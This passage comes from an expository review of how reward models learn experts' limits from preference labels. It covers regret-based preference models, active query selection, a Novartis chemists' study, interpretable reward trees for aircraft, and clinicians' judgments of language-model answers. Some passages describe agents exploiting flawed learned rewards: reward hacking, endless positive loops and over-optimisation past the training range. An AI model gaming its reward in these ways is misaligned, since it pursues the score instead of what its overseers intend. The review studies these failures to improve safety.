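and the regret model puts its negative into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the sum of rewards. For the pump, suppose the best possible total from the start is 30. One clip yields 13 but leaves the pressure climbing towards an unavoidable breach, so that the best total from there is 2. Its regret is 30 − 13 − 2 = 15. In another clip, the operator throttles back, which yields 9 and leaves a state worth 21, so its regret is zero. Partial return favours the first clip and regret favours the second.

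Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited regret-based labels on all pairs of clips of a given length, any reward that fits the labels best has the same optimal policies as the true reward, which is enough for training. This holds because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. These clips rank highest, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Labels based on partial return lack this guarantee when people never make mistakes, when runs can end at different times, or when each clip is a single step. In the last case, the labels contain no information about the discount factor.

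The first case matters for learning how severe a breach is. The earlier valve setting usually gives a safe output of 12 but occasionally repeats run C. An engineer who judges outcomes prefers 12 to run B's 10, and prefers run B to run C, whether C scores −6 or −186. An engineer who judges decisions prefers the valve setting if C scores −6 but rejects it if C scores −186, even when shown a run that happened to be safe. Labels about decisions can therefore provide information about the size of a penalty that error-free labels about outcomes cannot.

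The second case affects whether an agent stops when it should. When clips are equally long and labeled by partial return, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the labels, so they can't determine that constant. A large positive constant favors long runs, so an agent that should shut the pump down may keep it running.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching 50 online workers the rules of a delivery game and collecting 1,812 preferences from them. A van on a grid earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses along the way. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 per preference, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The two models typically gave people's choices a chance of about 57% and 54%, so regret fits better but neither fits well. Rewards learned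 with the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often when there were fewer than about 100 preferences to learn from, but both models always produced it with about 180 or more.

This is moderately good evidence about how people compare short clips, but weaker evidence about limits. The researchers told the workers the reward, including the loss for hitting a sheep, and discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which they are less likely to do when they lack expertise.

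If people do judge by regret, a method that assumes partial return learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. An agent trained on the exact advantage still has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true reward, and it usually learns faster. This may explain why the standard method works as well as it does.

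An approximate advantage is riskier because errors can give some loop of actions a positive total, which the agent can then repeat forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to finish. Adding clips that continue past the end of a run reduces this bias but does not remove it. The advantage also depends on how one environment behaves. If opening a valve is the best action on the old pump but bursts a pipe on the new one, the learned advantage still gives that action zero, whereas a true reward that penalised burst pipes would count against it.

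Researchers have not settled on one model of how people choose between clips. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add the rewards in a clip to their estimate of the reward that will follow. It also shows that assuming people use regret when they use partial return can produce a misaligned reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, which requires people to understand only what follows from the policy they are judging, not from the best possible one.

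The wording of the question can change which preference model fits the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked one group which path "has better immediate outcomes", and its answers moved significantly towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved answers only slightly towards regret, perhaps because people were already close to it. Each group had only nine people. They suggest collecting both kinds of label, since labels about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while labels about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For a limit, that would mean asking both whether a breach is bad and whether the risk of one was worth taking.

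### Finding pairs that matter

One way to use an expert's time well is to fit several scores to the same labels, then ask the expert about the pair on which the scores' predictions differ most. For example, a score with no pressure penalty and one with a penalty of 1,000 will give very different predictions for runs B and C. A common refinement, information gain, selects pairs for which each score strongly predicts a winner but the predicted winners differ. If two scores give B a 98% and a 2% chance of winning, the expert's answer provides about 0.86 bits of information on average about which score is right. If both give B a 50% chance, the answer provides none.

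In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared this kind of active selection with random selection for five ways of representing uncertainty. They used 12 simulated control tasks, with a pool of 150,000 pairs per task and only 60 queries. With synthetic labels, active selection significantly improved how well three of the five methods predicted unseen labels over the course of learning. An ensemble of separately trained networks gained the most. The gain for Zhou and Biyik's own method was not statistically significant, and the fifth method did slightly worse.

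With labels from crowd workers, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five, and none of them predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had conflicting preferences, which their methods could not represent. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to save labels, but it is weaker evidence about limits because the test measured average fit. If only 1.98% of test pairs involve a breach, a method could learn the limit perfectly and barely improve its average fit.

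Results for language models are also mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two kinds of selection on equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that several earlier selection methods did worse than random because they picked pairs of similarly good answers. Choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality worked better, which fits the finding by Pukdee and colleagues that large margins help. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a new selection method beat its rivals on a standard set of human preferences, while picking the most uncertain pairs lagged at first and caught up later. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), whose method lets people set bounds on each objective, found that replacing its active queries with random ones slowed learning significantly.

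None of these methods can select a breach that is not in the pool. Engineers could deliberately run the pump above 10, but the point of the limit is that nobody should. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by showing people synthetic behaviour that no agent has carried out. Their method first learns from random exploration how the environment responds to actions. It then uses that model to construct four kinds of imaginary run:

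- runs on which several learned scores disagree
- runs with a high predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- runs with a low predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- runs unlike any that the person has labelled so far

The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the method refits the score and constructs new runs. An agent trains on the score only after this process ends. Because the labels are categories, they also define the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone do not.

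In a simple navigation task, the learned score recognised 100% of unsafe states, and the agent never entered one. The older methods Reddy and colleagues used for comparison recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The improvement is much larger than any from choosing among existing pairs, although programs that knew the true answer stood in for people.

Whether a limit is learned also depends on how well the method can simulate dangerous situations. If random exploration never takes the pump above 10, the model has to extrapolate to predict what happens there. The method also favours runs that are realistic according to the model. Without this bias, the person judging the runs may not understand them, but if the bias is too strong, the method will rarely construct the unusual runs that would reveal a limit.

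## Where has experts' judgment carried over into a learned score?

In many experiments so far, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the expert. These experiments can show whether a method recovers a limit from labels that reflect it, but not whether a real expert's choices would reflect it. Drug discovery offers a better test because medicinal chemists routinely choose between molecules, and much of what guides their choices is unwritten.

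### The Novartis study

For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues collected over 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis over several months. For each question, the chemists saw two molecules and chose which one they would follow up in an early search for drug candidates. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague to get a quick gut reaction that could draw on anything from how drug-like a molecule looks to how hard it would be to make.

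They first checked whether there was anything to learn. In two pilot rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists all judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats in a different order. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, which is about 0.5 when people choose between two options equally often. Agreement between chemists (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two judges) was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If $p_e$ is 0.5, two chemists would agree on about 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier choices. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.60 and 0.59, but individual results ranged from 0.16 to 1.

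For the main study, the researchers treated all the chemists as a single judge and showed each pair of molecules to only one of them. They fitted a neural network with the Bradley-Terry model, using each molecule's fragments and calculated properties as inputs. After every 1,000 answers, they picked new pairs on which the network was most uncertain. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers also added a very small penalty on large scores, which centres them on zero. This zero point is a convention and doesn't mark the border between acceptable and unacceptable molecules.

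The study measured how well the score predicted choices using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If the chemist chose the left molecule in one pair and the right molecule in another, the AUROC is the chance that the score favours the left molecule more strongly in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On held-out pairs, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 choices to over 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when the study ended. On the pilot pairs, it levelled off at about 0.75.

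Disagreement among the chemists limits the AUROC that any score could reach. Suppose they split four to one on every pair. Two of them would then agree 68% of the time, about the rate in the pilot rounds, and even a score that always picked the majority's favourite would reach an AUROC of only 0.8. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the true limit could be higher, but with an AUROC of 0.75, the learned score clearly captured a substantial part of what there was to learn.

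The learned score also differed from the standard chemical metrics that the researchers calculated, none of which had a correlation with it much above 0.4. The closest was QED, a widely used hand-written score for drug-likeness that combines a few calculated properties with a list of undesirable chemical groups. A correlation of 0.4 means that QED accounts for about 16% of the variation in the learned score. Low correlations alone are weak evidence that the score captured new knowledge, since random numbers would correlate with QED even less. They are informative here only because the score also predicts the chemists' choices. Even so, many of these metrics were inputs to the learned score, so it could be combining several familiar properties in a way that no single correlation reveals.

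### What the score added to written filters

Novartis already had written rules, the NIBR filters, that flag molecules with undesirable chemical groups. The researchers did not apply them in the first pilot round, and some chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic. From the second pilot round on, the researchers removed every molecule that failed the filters. They also restricted molecular weight and QED, which left about 1.8 million molecules to draw from.

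The chemists in the main study therefore never had the chance to reject a molecule for a chemical group that the filters had already screened out, so the study did not cover those limits. The researchers advise users to run the filters before the score. Removing these molecules may also explain why agreement fell from 0.40 to 0.32, since chemists easily agree on a pair in which only one molecule is toxic. But the second round also had more chemists, so the cause is unclear.

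The labels could add knowledge that the filters lacked. Choung and colleagues examined molecules that had passed the filters but scored very poorly, and they show four examples. One contains a nitro group and another has a double bond at the end of a chain, both of which a simple written rule could catch. But they thought the molecules were unattractive mostly for broader reasons, such as being too complex, or being too flexible while also having many different features. They think rules for these broader problems are possible in theory, but would be difficult to write and unlikely to catch every case.

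The study's best support for learned rewards is that a score fitted to quick choices picked out molecules that trained chemists dislike and that rules written over years had failed to exclude. But the researchers judged these examples themselves, after seeing the scores, and call their judgment subjective. In a stronger test, other chemists would have sorted a mix of poorly scored and well-scored molecules without seeing the scores.

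The network also learned broad preferences about chemical fragments. Long carbon chains, thioureas and sugar-like structures scored among the worst, while pyrimidines and other rings common in modern drugs scored among the best. These preferences are sensible, but they describe what usually appeals to chemists. A limit would be a group that makes a molecule unacceptable however appealing the rest of it is, and average fragment scores cannot show whether the network learned any such limits.

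### Checks against drugs and outside data

Choung and colleagues also tested whether the learned score could tell real drugs from molecules that a computer assembled by combining atoms in every permitted way. The score separated the two groups clearly, while QED separated them poorly. Much of this difference may be due to size, because the computer's molecules were much smaller and QED falls as molecules get larger. When the researchers compared only smaller molecules, QED also separated the groups well. The learned score did better above 30 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), but neither score worked much better than chance on approved drugs with about 17 heavy atoms.

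The Practical Cheminformatics blog post *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023) independently tested the score on four sets of about 2,000 molecules each: marketed drugs, molecules from the chemistry literature, literature molecules that fail a set of written filters, and "odd" molecules with ring systems that do not occur in the literature database. The last two sets generally scored worse, although nobody had built their faults into the score. However, ordinary literature molecules scored better than marketed drugs. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the score was learned from literature molecules, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to predict which molecules will become drugs.

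In a comment on the post, the score's developers replied that users should apply the filters first, because the network's training data included no molecules that violate them. When the developers applied the filters, the learned score still separated the odd molecules from the ordinary ones, but QED no longer did. They added that the set of drugs included natural products, steroids and other structures that are unusual in small-molecule projects. The blogger had skipped the filters to try the score as he would normally use it on a project, and said he would probably still choose QED because he understands how it works.

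The unfiltered molecules scored worse on average, so some of the experts' distaste for bad chemical groups had carried over to cases outside the training data. But a limit has to hold for each molecule, so a worse average is not enough.

The researchers did not test whether the score predicts which drug candidates succeed. They suggest trying it in live projects with data on biological activity and toxicity, and report that Novartis chemists already use it to filter long lists of computer-generated molecules. The researchers also used the score to steer a program that generates new molecules, and found it useful to stop once scores approached the edge of the training range, about -9 or 9. Beyond that, the program produced some odd or chemically invalid molecules, an early sign of over-optimisation.

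In *E-GuARD*, Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues (2025) later used the Novartis score in place of chemists. They wanted to train a better detector of molecules that interfere with laboratory tests and appear to work when they do not. To do this, they generated molecules likely to interfere and used the score to select ones that would appeal to a chemist. This makes sense only if a molecule can score well and still have a serious fault. They did not measure how often this happens, but they used a separate model, trained on laboratory data, to detect interference.

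Leading language models of 2024 could not reliably supply the chemists' preferences without labels. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025), they often did no better than guessing on 1,000 of the Novartis questions, although the best of them outperformed every chemist in a separate test of chemical knowledge. This fits the idea that the preferences are partly tacit and hard to learn from textbooks. But the models saw each molecule only as a line of text, and today's models are much stronger, so the result may no longer hold.

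Asking chemists about a specific property can also help, depending on the chemist. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, a program designed molecules to be active at a dopamine receptor, inactive at hERG (a channel in heart cells whose blockage can be dangerous) and drug-like. Without human feedback, the program's predictor gave its best 500 molecules an average activity of 0.93, but the reference score was 0.50. Three chemists then each gave feedback on activity. The predictor's average error fell from 0.42 to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.10 respectively, but only the third chemist's feedback clearly improved the molecules, raising the reference score to 0.74. With that chemist, the score for avoiding hERG fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The drop was not statistically significant, but feedback on the main goal does not protect a limit that the chemists are not asked about.

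### What chemists agree on, and what they think they use

In an earlier Novartis study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) looked more closely at how consistent such judgments are. They asked 19 chemists to review about 4,000 small fragments in eight batches and select those worth developing. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.52 when a chemist judged the same fragment twice, but only 0.28 between different chemists. Individual chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of the fragments.

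Some of that range reflects differences in the chemists' strategies. Chemists who said they picked only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. Two chemists could therefore rank fragments in the same order and still disagree about how many to accept. Pairwise questions avoid this problem, which may be one reason agreement looked better in the later study, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

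At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, 7% that they rejected and 1% that they accepted, although on average they accepted almost half. This is encouraging for learning limits, because if experts agree more on what is unacceptable than on what is best, labels pooled from many of them should contain a clearer signal about the limits. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that people remember bad experiences better than good ones.

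The researchers also fitted two kinds of statistical model to each chemist's selections and compared the results with the chemist's own account. The models typically needed only one or two types of information, such as size or the arrangement of rings. The chemists reported using about eight, and the properties they named were not systematically related to the ones the models found. One chemist named several properties but not size, which was the most important factor in both models of that chemist's selections.

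A reward fitted to this chemist's selections would have included size, which the chemist would have left out of a written reward. So experts' choices can contain criteria that they would not write down. But every chemist also named properties that neither model could find in the selections. The chemists may have been wrong about using these properties, or they may have used them in only a few cases. A property that decides 10 fragments out of 4,000 barely improves a model's predictions, so a method that looks for the most predictive properties could easily miss it, and could miss a rare limit for the same reason.

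The models could learn exceptions that came up often enough. One chemist generally disliked fragments with a certain kind of atom in a ring, but accepted them if they also contained a carboxylic acid, perhaps because the acid gives chemists a convenient place to build on. Using only the chemist's selections, one of the two models learned this conditional preference, which a simple weighted sum of the two features would have missed.

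### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

A score learned from inconsistent labels can still do at least as well as the people who supplied them. Psychologists have known for over half a century that a simple statistical model of an expert's judgments often predicts outcomes better than the expert does.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had classified 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test scores. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they had learned from, with a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. A 2016 meta-analysis by Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann found that such models did better than human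 judges overall, with no clear evidence that the advantage depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

The explanation is that a model applies the same policy every time. A clinician may be tired, or influenced by the previous patient, and so judge two identical cases differently. Write a judgment as $J = M + E$, where $M$ is the part that the model reproduces and $E$ is everything else. If $E$ is unrelated to both $M$ and the true outcome $Y$, then

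$$\text{corr}(J, Y) = \text{corr}(M, Y) \times \frac{\sigma_M}{\sigma_J}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Since $J$ varies more than $M$, the ratio is below 1 and the expert does worse than the model. For example, if $M$ accounts for 64% of the variance in the judgments, the ratio is 0.8, so a model with a correlation of 0.50 would correspond to an expert with 0.40.

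This works only if everything the model discards is noise. Suppose the engineers from the pump example review 1,000 runs and reject five with excellent output and safe pressure because they can hear that a seal is cracked. A model that receives only output and pressure discards those five rejections as noise. Its scores may still agree with the engineers on the other 995 runs, and may well predict the pump's performance better than the engineers do on average, because the model is more consistent. But its scores reflect nothing of what the engineers know about cracked seals.

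Paul Meehl, who started much of this research, made a similar point in 1954. If a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that a formula fitted to ordinary weeks would not include them, and leaving them out hardly affects its accuracy.

Later work makes it even harder to credit these models with capturing subtle expertise. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the fitted weights with random ones that had the right signs. On Goldberg's patients, the models with random weights averaged a correlation of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the clinicians, and equal weights reached 0.34. The benefit came from adding up sensible quantities consistently, and the exact weights each clinician seemed to use contributed very little. If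 so, a hand-written sum of the same quantities would have worked about as well as a learned one.

Pooling the chemists in the Novartis study creates a further risk. Choung and colleagues suspected that chemists often relied on personal experience when a pair had no clear winner. Suppose one of the 35 chemists once worked on a project that failed because a certain chemical group damaged the liver, and now always avoids that group. The other 34 have not had that experience and sometimes choose it. The fitted score will mostly follow the 34, and the choices alone don't show whether the one chemist's avoidance reflects hard-won knowledge or a quirk. Fitting a separate score for each chemist would preserve the difference, but the 5,000 choices amount to only about 140 per chemist.

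### Rewards that people can read

Inspecting a neural network does not show which limits it has learned, so the evidence above had to come from comparing scores. Reward trees are easier to check. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is pressure above 10?". The answers place each step of a run in one of several categories, called leaves, and each leaf has a fixed reward. Anyone can read the tests and check whether they include the pressure limit.

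Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, build a tree from preferences in four steps:

1. Find a total score for each run that best explains the choices under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Divide each run's total equally among its steps, and set the reward of each leaf to the average over the steps that fall into it.
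3. Grow the tree by repeatedly adding the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices, and recalculate the leaves each time.
4. Remove tests that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree.

The method's second step can make it greatly underestimate the penalty for a short breach, even when it finds the right limit. Suppose a run of 20 steps has a total of −100, entirely because of one step above the pressure ceiling. Each step receives −5, including the 19 harmless ones. If no other run breaches the ceiling, the leaf for high pressure has a reward of −5, and an agent that breaches the ceiling for one step loses 5 instead of 100.

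Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used an earlier version of the method to learn rewards from real people's choices. They surveyed 62 people, most of them not experts, about four simple simulated tasks. The learned rewards worked well for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but failed for driving a small car to a goal and for getting through a maze. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs shown in the survey went straight ahead. The tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line, and the agent sometimes stayed there without moving towards the goal. This is another case of the confounding problem, and the tree made it easy to diagnose.

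The spacecraft task gave a small but direct example of a person's choices adding a limit to a reward. One participant compared landings while the agent was still learning. In the first attempt, the method stopped updating the reward after 100 runs, and the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed. The agent flew into the ground. In the second attempt, the participant gave about the same number of labels, around 600, but over a longer period of training. This time the tree gave a negative reward for descending faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down before landing.

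The participant was presumably just as opposed to crashing in the first attempt, but only later labels could respond to what the agent had learned to do, including the fast descents that the first reward encouraged. There was only one participant and one run of each kind, so luck may have affected the results. Anyone can easily see a crash, so this limit is also less demanding than most that experts know.

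The aircraft study aimed at real expertise. Fast-jet pilots recognise good handling when they see it but can't always explain it, and Bewley and colleagues wanted to turn that judgment into a reward. However, no pilots took part. Collecting enough labels from them would have been expensive, so a program generated all the choices from hand-written rewards that the researchers had spent several hours designing. For a task in which one jet chases another, the reward at each step was

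$$-\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{line-of-sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\big)$$

where the last bracket is 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. The altitude limit is therefore a large penalty in the hand-written reward, and the question is whether the method could recover it from choices alone.

The table below compares agents trained on rewards learned from 1,000 choices with agents trained directly on the hand-written reward. A score of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the hand-written one, and 1 means it worked no better than random actions. Each figure is the median of ten repeats.

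| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight path | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase an erratic jet | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

A negative figure means agents did slightly better with the learned reward, possibly because it gave them more helpful guidance along the way. Agents flew slightly worse with the trees than with the networks, although the trees more accurately predicted which option was chosen on the first and third tasks.

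The best tree for the chase task contained the exact test "altitude below 50" and gave a low reward below that altitude. An agent trained on this tree broke the limit in 8 of 500 flights. That result would be excellent for a preference that should hold most of the time, but a constraint would allow no violations.

Because the tree is readable, Bewley and colleagues could trace how it learned the rule. Only 4 of the 200 training flights had gone below the limit. In 49 comparisons, one of these flights was paired with a flight that had spent time in the neighbouring leaf, just across the altitude boundary, and the program chose the other flight every time. Rare breaches can therefore be enough to teach a limit if each appears in many comparisons and always loses. Here, the penalty of 100 at every step ensured that the breaching flights lost, and the breaches were also long, averaging more than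 seven steps out of 20. The same tree failed to learn that the ideal distance is 20, and the lowest distance used in any of its tests was 43.3. It might also have missed a milder limit or one that was broken more briefly.

The method also worked with a program that made mistakes, and performance dropped markedly only when about 20% of the program's choices were wrong. This is promising for learning from real pilots, though random errors are less of a threat to learning a limit than a pilot's failure to consider it at all. The tree also relied on 30 measurements, including altitude, that the researchers had chosen with help from aerospace engineers. The researchers did not specify which of these mattered, but the method could not have learned a limit that depended on anything else.

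## When do experts' choices fail to reflect the limits they know?

An expert can know a limit, state it when asked, and still choose an item that breaks it. Detecting this requires both the expert's overall choice and the same expert's opinion on safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had both in *Preferred, Not Safer*, which analysed 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. For each choice, a clinician read answers to a medical question from two of 13 language models, without knowing which models had written them, and picked the better answer. Clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure, such as dangerous or misleading advice.

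### How often choices and safety scores conflict

Elhassan and colleagues calculated two rates for each criterion. The safety contradiction rate is the share of choices in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored no higher, so it also includes ties. For harmlessness the rates were 4.0% and 46.0%, and for accuracy they were 2.1% and 39.0%. These figures come from about 5,160 choices with complete data. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the ties:

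| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Tie | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

Most of the 46% are ties, which are not evidence that the clinician ignored safety, so the figure gives only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. If both answers are harmless, the clinician has to choose between them on other grounds. When the two harmlessness scores did differ, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores, and people may score an answer generously if they prefer it.

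Ties matter more for fitting a reward, since a choice between two equally safe answers provides no information about safety. The 4.0% of choices that conflict with the safety ratings are worse. In these roughly 206 cases, the clinician rated one answer less safe and then chose it, so the overall choice didn't reflect what the clinician knew about safety. If such conflicts occur at random, a fitted reward can probably tolerate them, as the reward trees for aircraft did when nearly 20% of choices were wrong. But if they cluster on long, confident answers, the fitted score will favor polished answers even when they are harmful, and training on it will produce more of them. Elhassan and colleagues don't report whether the conflicts cluster or how many of the 206 chosen answers were dangerous. A conflict doesn't require a dangerous answer, since choosing one that scored +1 over one that scored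 +2 also counts.

### Do surface features outweigh safety?

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers tried to predict them from three groups of features separately. The safety group contained the accuracy and harmlessness scores. The surface group contained the answer's length and the clinician's ratings of its clarity and completeness. The behavioural group recorded whether the answer refused to help or told the user to seek care. They measured the fit of each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

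$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the choices under the fitted model and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood under guessing, so a model that does no better than guessing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Safety features scored 0.551, surface features 0.588 and behaviour 0.0002. Dividing each score by the total attributes 48.3% of the explained preference to safety features and about 51.7% to surface features.

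The shares can't show that clinicians care slightly more about presentation than about safety, because the feature groups overlap heavily. The fit with all the features together was 0.731, far below 1.139, the sum of the separate figures. Adding the other features to safety improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the others to the surface group improves it by 0.14. The remaining 0.41 or so, more than half of what the full model explains, could be credited to either group.

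"Surface" is also a poor name for completeness. If an answer recommends a drug without mentioning that patients with kidney failure must not take it, the answer is incomplete, and that omission makes it unsafe. A fairer test would have put only length and formatting in the surface group.

The comparison between models is even weaker. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the preference scores and failure rates it lists for 12 models have a correlation of about −0.06, which is almost no relationship.

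Even a correlation near zero is hard to interpret, because the models did not all face the same cases. A model's failure rate depends on how hard its cases were, but each choice compares two answers to the same case, so a model could easily win most of its comparisons on hard cases and still have a high failure rate. Five of the 12 models also had to read electrocardiograms, and they failed on accuracy in 26% to 42% of ratings, compared with 0% to 18% for the other seven. Elhassan and colleagues say that the figures are not a direct comparison of the models.

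The study is therefore good evidence that a clinician's overall choice does not fully reflect their view of safety, but not that clinicians prefer style to safety.

### Several criteria in one choice

Clinicians' explanations help show why a choice may reveal little about safety. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked language models their own questions and compared two replies. Only 153 of the preferences came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity. Clinicians could give these reasons even if they valued accuracy more than detail, because detail is what separates two accurate replies. This fits the large number of ties in the other study.

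Wu and colleagues also provide evidence that style had little influence on which models did well. Preferred replies were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But after the researchers controlled for length, headings, lists, bold type and citations, the models' ratings correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. Length no longer had a clear effect, although lists and bold type did. Style could still matter for a learned reward. If bold type makes every model's replies slightly more popular, the ranking of models stays the same, but a model trained on the reward can still gain by using more bold type.

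Experts may also fail to notice a hazard because the answer in front of them is persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

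These radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a fluent paragraph. According to the review, fluent language plausibly makes the problem worse, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. The experts did not compare two answers in either experiment, and a second answer with different advice might prompt them to check. Still, the fall among very experienced radiologists is large enough that it is unsafe to assume that experts will apply a limit just because they know it.

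### What lay judges miss, and what nobody can see

Asking about safety separately helps only if the judge can recognise the hazard. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had a language model reply to people's posts about their problems in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. They looked particularly at endorsement, which means agreeing with the writer's account of what happened or who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also strengthen an interpretation that is making the person miserable.

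Two clinically trained annotators and 94 members of the public judged replies using versions of the same detailed checklist. Where both annotators agreed that a kind of endorsement was present, a majority of the lay judges spotted it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). The figure for comfort was 86%. Lay judges also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, although in the larger set of replies the friend endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations.

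A reward fitted to these helpfulness ratings would therefore be unlikely to penalise endorsement. But there were only 30 cases, and the confidence interval for the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. Friend and therapist also differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so equal helpfulness ratings are not very surprising. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa of 0.40), so the 30 cases are the ones clear enough for both to notice.

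*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar gap. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. Because several people judged each conversation, a majority would probably be wrong less often than this.

When asked a separate question, the clinicians in the preference study recorded a safety concern that their choice had not reflected. The lay judges, by contrast, often missed the endorsement even when asked about it directly, so they would need training, or an expert would have to replace them.

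Some hazards are invisible to experts too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate language models' responses to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist pointed out that the risk depends on how isolated the user is, whom they might consult and what they will do next, and said that "we don't know these things about the user". A clinician can normally ask, or see the patient again in a month. A psychiatrist who sees only one message and one response may know which patients the advice would endanger but can't tell whether this user is one of them. More labels would not supply that information, just as they would not supply the torque missing from the robot videos.

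### When experts apply different limits

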